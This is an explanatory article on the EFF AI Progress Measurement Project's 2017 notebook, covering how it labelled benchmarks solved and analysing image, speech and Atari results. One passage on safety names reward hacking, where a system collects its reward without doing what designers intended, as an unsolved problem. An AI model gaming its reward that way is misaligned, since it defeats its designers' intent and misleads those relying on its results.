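# What the EFF AI Progress Measurement Project Found on Vision, Games and Language Benchmarks

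## What the project recorded and when it called a benchmark solved

The EFF AI Progress Measurement Project was a public collection of test scores from artificial intelligence (AI) research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, built and maintained it during 2017. Its original authors were Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, and his colleague Yomna Nasser. AI researchers often test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed tests with known answers, and publish the scores in papers scattered across many conferences and websites. Eckersley and Nasser copied those scores into one open Jupyter notebook, a web page that mixes text with working code. The notebook also contained graphs, tables and some short remarks.

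### Origin, purpose and end

EFF launched the project in June 2017 with a blog post, which InformationWeek's *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* credits to Eckersley and Gennie Gebhart. In the post, EFF asked about "the ratio of hype to real progress" and which problems machine learning had solved well, nearly solved or hardly touched. There was no good single place to look this up, so EFF proposed to make one and asked researchers to help. EFF was mainly interested in policy. It wanted to know which types of AI it needed to start engaging with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and it argued that journalists and policymakers should be able to anticipate risks instead of reacting to them.

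The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, funded the project. Its *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) records a meeting in May 2016, when it was looking for ways to support policy work on long-term AI. According to its *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016), Open Philanthropy made a $199,000 grant that November for preliminary work led by Eckersley on policy questions about AI progress.

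Eckersley and Nasser wanted the project to supply evidence for conversations about the state of the art in particular areas of AI. In the introductory file that came with the project's code, they wrote that they did not know when artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person) would arrive and that the project was "not meant to answer this question".

Much of the data came from people who already kept lists. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) credit eight such collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables of computer vision results, Gabriel Synnaeve's record of speech recognition scores, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs, and Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six domains. They filled the gaps from the research literature. EFF stopped updating the notebook after 2017.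 It keeps the notebook online for historical interest and warns readers not to treat it as current.

Others used EFF's data. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among the data providers for the first AI Index, a statistical survey of the field that appeared in late 2017. Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published results on each benchmark, wrote an import program for EFF's tables and included it in its collection tool, *sota extractor*. Eckersley also co-authored a well-known report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with several people who had contributed to the notebook or advised on it.

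### From a published score to a point on a graph

The fullest surviving record is a stored version of Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (the "saved 2017 copy"), which includes all its tables and has a newest entry dated 21 August 2017. Its data is organized in three levels. A problem is a broad category of task, such as image classification. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a score on a named test dataset. A measurement is one algorithm's score on one metric at one date. Problems can contain smaller problems. For example, vision contains image classification, which contains pedestrian detection.

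Eckersley and Nasser also tagged problems by subject and, in some cases, by how they compare with human ability. The tag "agi" marks things most capable humans can do, "super" marks things only the very best humans or human organisations can do, and "verysuper" marks things nobody can do yet. They called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", but a familiar one.

In December 2015, a team from Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) posted the lowest error rate in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The project recorded this result as a row in its ImageNet table, with the date 2015-12-10, the name MSRA, the error 0.03567 (about 3.6%) and the source "ILSVRC2015 Results", where ILSVRC is the contest's initials. One line of code enters the measurement, and the notebook's software uses such lines to draw both the table and a graph of error against date,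 where the MSRA result is a single point.

The same team's paper on its method, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reported 93.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and the project recorded that score as another measurement in a separate table. One paper often yields several measurements, so the 1,636 measurements in the saved 2017 copy come from a smaller number of papers.

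### What the three labels meant

The notebook ends with a list of every metric, each labelled "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?". A metric was labelled "SOLVED" if an algorithm had reached its target score, often a human one, or if the project had manually marked it as solved. "Not solved" meant that the metric had a target but no recorded score had reached it.

The question mark almost certainly meant only that the metric had no target, not that the project doubted whether it was solved. The code for the five pedestrian detection metrics gives each a name and a web link but no target, and all five carry a "?". One metric was for a single system that could solve every other solved problem in the notebook. The code explicitly sets it to unsolved, but it still came out as "?". CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, has a "?" beside its name despite having 35 results in the saved 2017 copy, so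 the mark did not mean a lack of data.

A slightly later copy, from around 9 September 2017, fits the same interpretation. It lists both scores for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test, as "not solved" instead of "?", presumably because Eckersley and Nasser had since added targets. A text compression metric went from "not solved" to "SOLVED" in the same few weeks.

Whether the project called a benchmark solved also depended on the exact terms of the test. For bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks, the project marked the version with 10,000 training examples per task as solved and the version with 1,000 as not solved. In speech recognition, researchers disagreed about the human error rate, and therefore about the target.

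### Why "61 of 129" misleads

The authors' own totals for the saved 2017 copy are 57 problems and 129 metrics, with 61 of the metrics solved. A reader could easily take this to mean that AI had conquered nearly half of what the notebook covered. Sorting the labels by subject gives a rather different picture. The grouping and the counts in this table are calculated from the authors' list:

| Subject | Solved | Not solved | "?" | All metrics |
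|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari video games | 46 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Speech recognition | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Image classification and related tasks | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Privacy and fairness methods | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chess and Go | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Questions about images | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Translation and conversation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Language modelling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
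| Pedestrian detection | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything else | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | **61** | **27** | **41** | **129** |

Atari games account for 46 of the 61 solved metrics because the project gave each game its own metric. One unsolved game, Pitfall, seems to be listed twice under different spellings. Speech recognition has only ten metrics. If the project had averaged the games into one score, as researchers often do, the headline figure would have been quite different, even though the machines' abilities were the same. Outside Atari, 15 of 71 metrics were solved, or 21%. That figure isn't a fair measure of progress either, because 41 of the 71 had no verdict. Half of the remaining 30 were solved.

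Three of the 15 have no score or target. They are techniques for training on private data without collecting it in one place and for equalising a model's error rates between groups of people. The project manually marked all three as solved and linked each one to a research paper, so "solved" here means roughly that somebody had published a method. It does not show whether companies used such methods, or whether the methods were enough to make a deployed system private or fair.

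The project counted solved problems separately from solved metrics, and the totals for problems are much lower. It listed four vision metrics as solved but none of its six vision problems. It also listed 46 games as solved but no problem in real-time gaming. Eckersley and Nasser evidently did not think that meeting a target meant the underlying task was solved.

More than half of the problems, 34 of 57, had no metric. The project explained that the metrics were either missing from the notebook or did not exist in the open literature. The gap was clearest in safety, although the project hoped to inform work on technical safety. None of the eleven problems tagged as safety was solved. They included resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and the avoidance of reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended.

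The only safety metrics were the five pedestrian detection datasets, and a programmer's note in the code shows that the authors had not yet imported any results for them. Tuning a pedestrian detector to miss fewer people tends to produce more false alarms, and the authors hadn't decided how to put that trade-off on a single scale. The zero beside "safety" therefore reflects how little there was to measure with in 2017, and doesn't show whether the detectors were improving.

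### Which results went in

Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to concentrate on results "at or near the frontier of best performance" on the date of publication, but also welcomed other notable results that gave a sense of the field. The tables therefore include both. On CIFAR-10, for example, the best score to date reached 96.53% in February 2015, while an entry from three months later scored 75.86%. An average of all the entries for a given year would mostly reflect which results contributors chose to enter. The best score to date is a safer guide to progress, though it depends on someone having entered the record-setting result.

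The notebook also has no data on training speed or efficiency. The project wanted to track these and invited volunteers to start. Without that data, readers can't tell whether a better score came from a cleverer method or a much larger computer.

Some of the project's dates may be wrong because researchers often post a paper online and then revise it, sometimes with improved scores. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to use the date of the first version that contained a given result. If a revision improved on the original scores, contributors were to enter the original ones, or both if both were interesting. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they "didn't check this carefully" for roughly the first 100 of the 1,636 measurements, or about 6%. Those first entries may well have been for the best-known benchmarks.

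Many older rows are also dated 1 July, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day in a known year. Such errors probably shift a score's date by some months. That hardly matters for handwritten digit recognition, where the entries start in 2002, but it could badly distort an estimate of the rate of progress on a benchmark only a year or two old.

### Solved and saturated

A metric that is solved in the notebook's sense can still be a useful test if it isn't saturated. A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation: the leading models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation,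 which a new kind of model may end. They leave human performance out of the definition because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. By their measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

Their index starts from the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, and divides it by the standard error of that gap, meaning the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

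$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. The standard error shrinks as the number of test questions grows. Akhtar and colleagues replace that number with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison.

The formula can also be applied, as a rough illustration, to the notebook's scores for CIFAR-10, which the EFF project labelled solved. The five best scores in the saved 2017 copy range from 94.38% to 96.53%, on a test of 10,000 pictures. That gives an $S$ of about 0.59, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as moderate saturation. If the formula uses the full 10,000 instead of its square root, $S$ falls to almost zero, and the five systems are clearly distinct. In the original study, the same change left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same class, although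 their ranking stayed much the same.

Even this rough exercise is impossible with the ImageNet table. Eckersley and Nasser entered little more than each year's best result, so the table does not show how close the runners-up were.

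## Error rates in image classification and speech recognition

The ImageNet table has about one entry a year, which makes it the notebook's simplest record of progress. The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. The notebook records top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five of a program's guesses are wrong.

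### Seven years of ImageNet

The errors in this table come from Eckersley and Nasser. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Entry | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.3 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 28% |
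| 2014 | VGG | 7.4% | 4.3 | 37% |
| 2015 | MSRA | 3.6% | 3.8 | 52% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% |

One way to summarise such a series is the yearly rate of error reduction:

$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{e_{\text{last}}}{e_{\text{first}}}\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $e_{\text{first}}$ and $e_{\text{last}}$ are the first and last errors, and $t$ is the number of years between them. The first and last ImageNet entries are 6.89 years apart, so

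$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{2.251}{28.191}\right)^{1/6.89} \approx 0.307$$

The error fell by about 31% a year, halving roughly every 23 months. Eckersley and Nasser published the errors but no rates, so this and the other yearly rates below are calculated from their tables.

How much progress slowed after 2015 depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or proportions. The error fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points a year up to the 2015 contest and by only 0.8 a year after it. The proportional rate dropped much less, from 32% a year to 25%. The 52% fall in 2015 looks exceptional partly because that entry came 16 months after the one before, while the last two gaps are under ten months each. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many photographs a program will get wrong. The last two contests together, for example, removed about 13 errors per 1,000 pictures. But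 proportions are fairer to the later entrants, because a system with a 3.6% error can't improve by four more points.

The table above omits one row, dated 10 April 2015, which lists an error of 4.58% and has "withdrawn" in place of the algorithm's name. The result came from Deep Image, a system built by the Chinese technology company Baidu. That June, the contest's organisers said a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months (ImageNet, 2015). The limit was two submissions a week, which would have allowed about 48 in that time.

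Extra submissions matter because each one returns a score on the test, so a team can try many small changes and keep those that raise the score, even if they would not help with other photographs. According to *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015), the organisers thought the feedback might have helped Baidu in this way and asked the team to stay out of the contest for a year. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake. The same article gives errors of 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The notebook omits both, though they would have been records between the 2014 and 2015 contests. These omissions do not affect the overall rate, which depends only on the first and last rows.

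### Old records on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The lowest error rate on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, is 0.21%, from June 2013. That is 21 misread digits in a test set of 10,000, which left little room for improvement. The saved 2017 copy lists 25 later results, and none is better. The closest misread 23 digits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even before 2013, the lowest error rate had fallen by only about 9% a year, from 0.56% in 2002.

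None of the notebook's 25 later CIFAR-10 entries beats the record of 96.53% accuracy set in February 2015, but there was still room to improve. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested published models that scored 97.1% and 98.4% on the same images. The better model's error rate was 1.6%, less than half the notebook's best of 3.47%.

The apparent stall probably has two causes. Of the 25 later entries, 24 date from before August 2016, so researchers published plenty of results in those 17 months, but none in the table set a record. The notebook's only entry after that is from April 2017, so its coverage is too thin to show whether anyone had done better by the time EFF stopped updating it.

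Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, are further evidence that the methods were still improving. The record accuracy rose twice in 2016, to 75.72% and then 77.29%. The system that reached 77.29% ranked below the best 2015 system on CIFAR-10, where it scored 95.38%, but above it on CIFAR-100, where the 2015 system scored 73.61%.

### Did the gains carry over to new photographs?

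Researchers had tuned their programs on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for nearly a decade. Baidu broke a rule, but thousands of experiments on one test set could in principle create the same false impression of progress even when researchers followed the rules. To check whether this had happened, Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet images, using the original sources and labelling instructions. They then ran old and new models on the new sets.

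Every model Recht and colleagues tested was less accurate on their new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With five guesses allowed per image, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which they compare to losing about five years of progress.

They considered chance, overfitting to the old test and a difference in the images themselves. Chance could account for only about one point with 10,000 pictures. If overfitting were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact they tended to lose less, and the ranking of models barely changed. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was close to a straight line:

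$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

For the notebook's best score of 96.53%, this formula gives about 90.4% on the new images, an error rate nearly three times as high. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet images.

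The slope of 1.69 means that each point gained on the old test came with an average gain of 1.69 points on the new one. ImageNet had a slope of 1.11. This is good evidence that the progress was real, but the choice of scale matters here too. From AlexNet to the best model in the study, accuracy with a single guess rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones, while the error fell by 61% on the old images and 50% on the new. A yearly rate of error reduction calculated from the old test would therefore be too high for new photographs.

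*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* tested five human labellers on both the original and the new images, using a scoring method that accepts more than one correct label. Each person's accuracy differed by no more than 1% between the two sets, while models were 5% to 8% less accurate on the new images. A program that matches a person's score on the original ImageNet test can therefore still do worse than that person on another set of ordinary photographs.

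### Word error rate and Switchboard

Speech recognition programs turn recordings into text. Researchers usually score them by word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words (substitutions), $D$ the number of missing words (deletions), $I$ the number of extra words (insertions) and $N$ the number of words spoken. Hugging Face's *Evaluation metrics for ASR* illustrates the errors with the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". If a program transcribes this as "the cat sit on the", it makes one substitution and one deletion in six words, a word error rate of 33%. Because extra words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

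The notebook's longest speech recognition record is for Switchboard, a set of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The error rate fell from 16.1% in August 2011 to 5.5% in March 2017, a relative decline of about 18% a year.

That rate comes from an unusually good period. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000. Error then fell by under 2% a year over the eleven years to the notebook's first entry, in 2011, although that entry may not have been the best system of its time. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives the best published result as 4.3%, a fall of roughly 5% a year after March 2017. Progress on Switchboard therefore slowed sharply even in proportional terms, unlike progress on ImageNet after 2015.

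### Microsoft, IBM and the human error rate

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had matched people on Switchboard. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" with no clear source. They made their own measurement by slipping the test recordings into a weekly batch of work for a commercial transcription service, where one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The professional transcribers' error rate was 5.9% and the system's was 5.8%.

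A human error rate of 5.9% seemed high to IBM's researchers. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers and a senior checker, who listened to the recordings several times. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the audio. After checking, the transcribers' error rates were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%. IBM's own system had set a new record of 5.5%, but Saon and colleagues wrote that human parity was "not achieved yet".

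| Human figure | Human error | Microsoft's system (5.8%) | IBM's system (5.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate | 4.0% | Worse than human | Worse than human |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | Worse | Worse |
| IBM's weakest transcriber | 5.6% | Worse | Better |
| Microsoft's transcription service | 5.9% | Better | Better |

The notebook lists Switchboard as solved, with a best error rate of 5.5%. Unless Eckersley and Nasser marked it as solved by hand, their target must have been 5.5% or higher. Microsoft's figure for human error is that high but IBM's lowest is not, so the label depended on whose transcribers counted as "human". The later 4.3% result would meet IBM's standard, but not the old 4% one.

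More careful measurement won't fully settle the matter. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) calls the human error rate "somewhat murky" and asks how much effort human transcribers should be allowed. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective ground truth apart from human transcription, so these studies compare some transcribers with others. That paper still gives 5.8% as the low end of human error, eight years after IBM measured 5.1%.

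Switchboard was also an easy test for machines in one respect, because 36 of its 40 test speakers appear in the training data, and Saon and colleagues say their models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. One of their component models had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and between 9.6% and 12.7% on five other sets of recordings. As with ImageNet, the headline result overstated performance, but the improvements were real. The changes that cut this model's Switchboard error by 10% also cut its error on the other sets by 8% to 12%.

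On CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, parity with human transcribers was "a distant dream" for IBM. Its system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for the best transcriber. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3% on the same calls, high enough for Microsoft to claim parity there as well. The notebook lists IBM's 10.3% under a metric whose name suggests the full test, Switchboard and CallHome together, and sets no target for that metric.

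### "Solved" at one word in eight

LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings, and "test-other" is its harder test set. The notebook lists test-other as solved with a best error rate of 12.51%, or about one error for every eight words. This is probably because *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper from Baidu, reports a human error rate of 12.69%. Baidu's researchers paid two online workers to transcribe each clip and kept the better transcript. The workers spent about 27 seconds on a clip of about five seconds and took far less care than IBM's transcribers.

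There was a great deal left to gain. By 2018 the best result listed in *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) was 7.64%, from a combination of eight systems. That is 39% below the error at which the notebook already considered the test solved. (The same list gives Deep Speech 2's error as 12.69%, which is actually the human workers' figure. The system itself scored 13.25%. Copying mistakes of this sort are a hazard for any project that compiles published scores.)

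Noise made a much bigger difference. For the CHiME test, people read newspaper sentences aloud on a bus, in a café, on the street and in a pedestrian area. In the notebook, the error rate on these recordings fell from 67.94% in December 2014 to 21.79% a year later, a relative reduction of 68%. Both results came from Baidu's Deep Speech systems, and two results from one research group are not enough to establish a trend.

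*Deep Speech 2* also compares its system with people on CHiME. On clean recordings of the sentences, the system's error rate was 3.34% and the human rate was 3.46%. With real background noise, the rates rose to 21.79% for the system and 11.84% for people. The system used only one of the six available microphones, so it could have done better with more. People also made fewer errors than the system on American, Commonwealth and European accents, and about as many on Indian accents.

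Eckersley and Nasser entered Baidu's scores on the clean and noisy versions of CHiME without a target, and both are marked "?". If they had used the human figures from the same paper as targets, the clean version would have been "SOLVED" and the noisy one "not solved". None of the notebook's five solved speech metrics tests speech against a noisy background.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

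The yearly rates vary widely:

| Benchmark | First error | Best error | Period | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 3.5% | 2011–2015 | 38% |
| ImageNet | 28.2% | 2.3% | 2010–2017 | 31% |
| House numbers from street photographs | 4.9% | 1.7% | 2012–2015 | 28% |
| Switchboard | 16.1% | 5.5% | 2011–2017 | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.56% | 0.21% | 2002–2013 | 9% |

Error rates fell nearly twice as fast in image classification as in speech recognition, but this doesn't mean that machine vision improved nearly twice as fast. A missed word and five wrong guesses about a photograph are different kinds of failure, and the tables don't show how hard it is to remove one compared with the other. The rates also cover different periods. Extending the CIFAR-10 calculation from the 2015 record to the table's last entry in 2017 would lower its rate from 38% to 26%. Errors in the answer key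 also limit how low a measured error rate can go. *Deep Speech 2* puts them at rarely more than 1% for its speech tests, which matters much more when the measured error rate is 3% than when it is 16%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way around some of these problems. Working at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, they estimated the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on a single scale:

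$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is larger for benchmarks whose questions are about equally hard. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including recent tests of mathematics and science. They found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

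Near the top of the S-curve, each equal step in capability multiplies the error by about the same factor. If the curve is right, proportional reductions in error measure progress there better than percentage points do. By that measure, progress in the notebook's ImageNet data was about a third slower after 2015 than before. The slowdown looks much larger in percentage points, with the annual reduction in error falling from 4.7 points to 0.8.

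Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The units are also hard to interpret, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has since added human baselines to the scale.

The method also needs models with scores on several of the same tests. Some of the notebook's image systems meet this requirement, such as Network in Network, which has scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and the house-number dataset. The speech systems have no scores on any image test, so the notebook's data can't place Switchboard and ImageNet on a common scale.

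## Scores in Atari games and chess

The notebook's games data is also hard to put on one scale, because every Atari game awards points in its own way. Atari games make up most of the notebook's solved metrics, and nearly all their scores come from reinforcement learning. In this method, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives rewards such as game points, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward.

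### Why researchers chose Atari

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play hundreds of the console's games. The games are well suited to testing general methods because they differ widely and their designers meant them to challenge people. The score also serves as a ready-made reward.

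*Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) describes an agent that sees a picture of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 actions, which combine the joystick positions with the fire button. The games are much simpler than modern ones, but they were hard for a program without game-specific knowledge.

Eckersley and Nasser imagined a "ladder of games" of growing complexity and thought published agents were on its first few rungs. They wrote that agents played "most but not all" of the Atari games better than humans. This matches the saved 2017 copy, which labels 46 of 57 games (81%) as solved if Pitfall's two entries count as one.

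No single agent had mastered all 46 games. Different algorithms could reach the targets in different games, and researchers normally trained a fresh copy of their agent for each one. An algorithm from March 2017, which makes random changes to a neural network and favours those that raise the score, has the highest Atlantis score in the notebook, 1,267,410 points, but it scored 9.5 in Breakout, barely more than the best method of 2012.

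### The eleven unsolved games

The human scores in this table are a professional games tester's average scores in a 2015 experiment by DeepMind, an AI company. That experiment did not include three of the games.

| Game | Best score in the notebook | Date | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 4,461 | Nov 2015 | 6,875 |
| Asteroids | 5,093 | Apr 2016 | 13,157 |
| Battle Zone | 37,150 | Nov 2015 | 37,800 |
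| Bowling | 102 | Feb 2016 | 155 |
| Gravitar | 805 | Mar 2017 | 2,672 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 259 | Jul 2012 | 4,367 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,519 | Jan 2016 | 15,693 |
| Pitfall | 0 | Nov 2015 | |
| Private Eye | 15,095 | Jul 2017 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −8,857 | Nov 2015 | |
| Solaris | 8,342 | Jul 2017 | |

The games labelled "not solved" range from Battle Zone, which agents nearly solved, to Montezuma's Revenge, where they failed almost completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps. The first points come from a key, and to reach it the player must climb down ladders, make several jumps and avoid a rolling skull. An agent that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it has no reward to learn from.

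The highest Montezuma's Revenge score in the notebook is also the oldest. Of the 18 entries from 2015 onwards, nine are zero and the rest lie between 22 and 84. The table misses at least one better result. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Miles Brundage (2018) mentions a 2016 paper in which one run scored well above the human tester, though other runs did not reproduce it. Brundage had given a 70% chance that an agent would reliably beat the tester by a clear margin in 2017, but none did.

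Pitfall presents the same difficulty, since its treasures are many screens apart, but some hazards along the way also take away points. An agent that explores therefore usually loses points before it gains any. One entry is as low as −427, and the best is 0, which an agent can get by avoiding both hazards and treasures.

In Private Eye the player drives around a city looking for clues and stolen goods, and again the rewards are rare. No agent in the notebook had scored above 2,600 until July 2017, when one reached 15,095, about 22% of the tester's score. Agents also scored less than half as much as the tester in Asteroids and Ms. Pac-Man, where points come constantly, so rare rewards don't explain every failure.

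### Breakout, Asterix and Bowling

Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, shows how much the methods changed in five years:

| Year | Method | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | SARSA | 6.1 | Learned the value of actions from picture features that researchers had designed |
| 2013 | DQN | 225 | Used a neural network to learn its own features from the pixels |
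| 2015 | DQN, improved | 401 | Added a second, slower-changing copy of the network to steady the learning |
| 2016 | A3C | 767 | Ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled what they learned |
| 2017 | C51 | 748 | Predicted the range of possible future rewards, not only their average |

The largest proportional gain came with DQN (deep Q-network). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it and reported that it beat a human expert in three of the seven games it was tried on. The notebook somewhat exaggerates that first step, because the 225, labeled "DQN best", is the score from the best single game, while the 401 is an average over 30 games. By 2015 the agent had discovered how to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, a strategy that good human players use.

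The apparent stall in Breakout scores after 2016 is weak evidence about the methods, because a game offers at most 864 points and an agent that averages 767 is already close to that maximum.

The notebook's best Asterix score rose from 6,012 in February 2015 to 364,200 that December. Most of the jump came from combining two improvements to DQN. Prioritised replay makes an agent train more often on the past experiences it can learn most from. A duelling network estimates how good a situation is separately from how good each action is. In the same kind of test, the duelling network alone scored 15,840 and prioritised replay alone scored 22,485, so the combination scored about 16 times as high as prioritised replay alone.

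The date of the jump is less certain. The table lists the combined result four weeks before its first entry for prioritised replay alone, so at least some of its dates can't be when a method first appeared.

The best score in Bowling rose only from 44 in 2012 to 70 at the end of 2015. The way DQN learned may partly explain this. DeepMind's researchers counted every positive reward during training as 1, whatever its size, so that they could use the same settings for every game. They acknowledged that the agent then couldn't tell large rewards from small ones, a distinction that matters a great deal in bowling. The highest score in the notebook, 102, came from Pop-Art, a 2016 method that rescales rewards automatically and doesn't need to count them all as 1.

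The error rate on ImageNet fell in every contest, but the record score in an Atari game could stay the same for years and then multiply within months. A yearly rate of improvement for one game would therefore depend almost entirely on which months it covered.

### Scoring against a human player

An average of raw scores across games would be meaningless. C51 scored 949,604 in Video Pinball and 20.9 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. A 1% improvement in Video Pinball would add more than 9,000 points to the total, far more than a perfect score in Pong. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling dealt with this in 2012 by measuring each agent against very simple ones, such as one that nearly always repeats the same action.

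DeepMind's 2015 experiment used a human scale instead. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

$$100 \times \frac{401.2 - 1.7}{31.8 - 1.7} \approx 1{,}327\%$$

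With the same two reference scores, SARSA comes to 15% and A3C to 2,542%.

These percentages depend heavily on the tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound. A score of 100% is therefore roughly what a capable newcomer can do, and is far below the best human scores. DQN trained on the equivalent of 38 days of play.

DeepMind counted 75% as human-level, and DQN reached that in 29 of 49 games. Eckersley and Nasser evidently used a higher threshold, since they listed Battle Zone as not solved even though the notebook's best score for it works out to 98% on this scale.

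Human-normalised scores can still be misleading when averaged. In Boxing, random play earned 0.1 points and the human tester only 4.3, so DQN's 71.8 points became a normalised score of 1,707%. A few such games can dominate the mean, so Brundage considers the median (the score in the middle game when all are ranked by score) arguably more meaningful. The median can also mislead, because an agent can raise it without scoring any points in Montezuma's Revenge.

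### Where the tables mislead

An Atari game always begins the same way and has no randomness of its own, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. To counter this, researchers varied the starting position in two ways, and the notebook's tables mix results from both. In tests labelled "noop", the agent first does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. In tests labelled "hs", it starts from a position in one of 100 games played by human experts.

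The choice of starting position can affect a score more than the choice of algorithm. The duelling network scored 4,461 in Alien from a "noop" start and 1,487 from a human one. All of A3C's results come from human starts and all of C51's from "noop" starts, so their Breakout scores of 767 and 748 do not show which algorithm was better.

The tables include scores from training runs of different lengths. For example, they list one version of A3C as scoring 2,215 in Space Invaders after a day's training and 15,731 after a longer run. They also include an algorithm that trained for one hour, but don't record how many computers it used.

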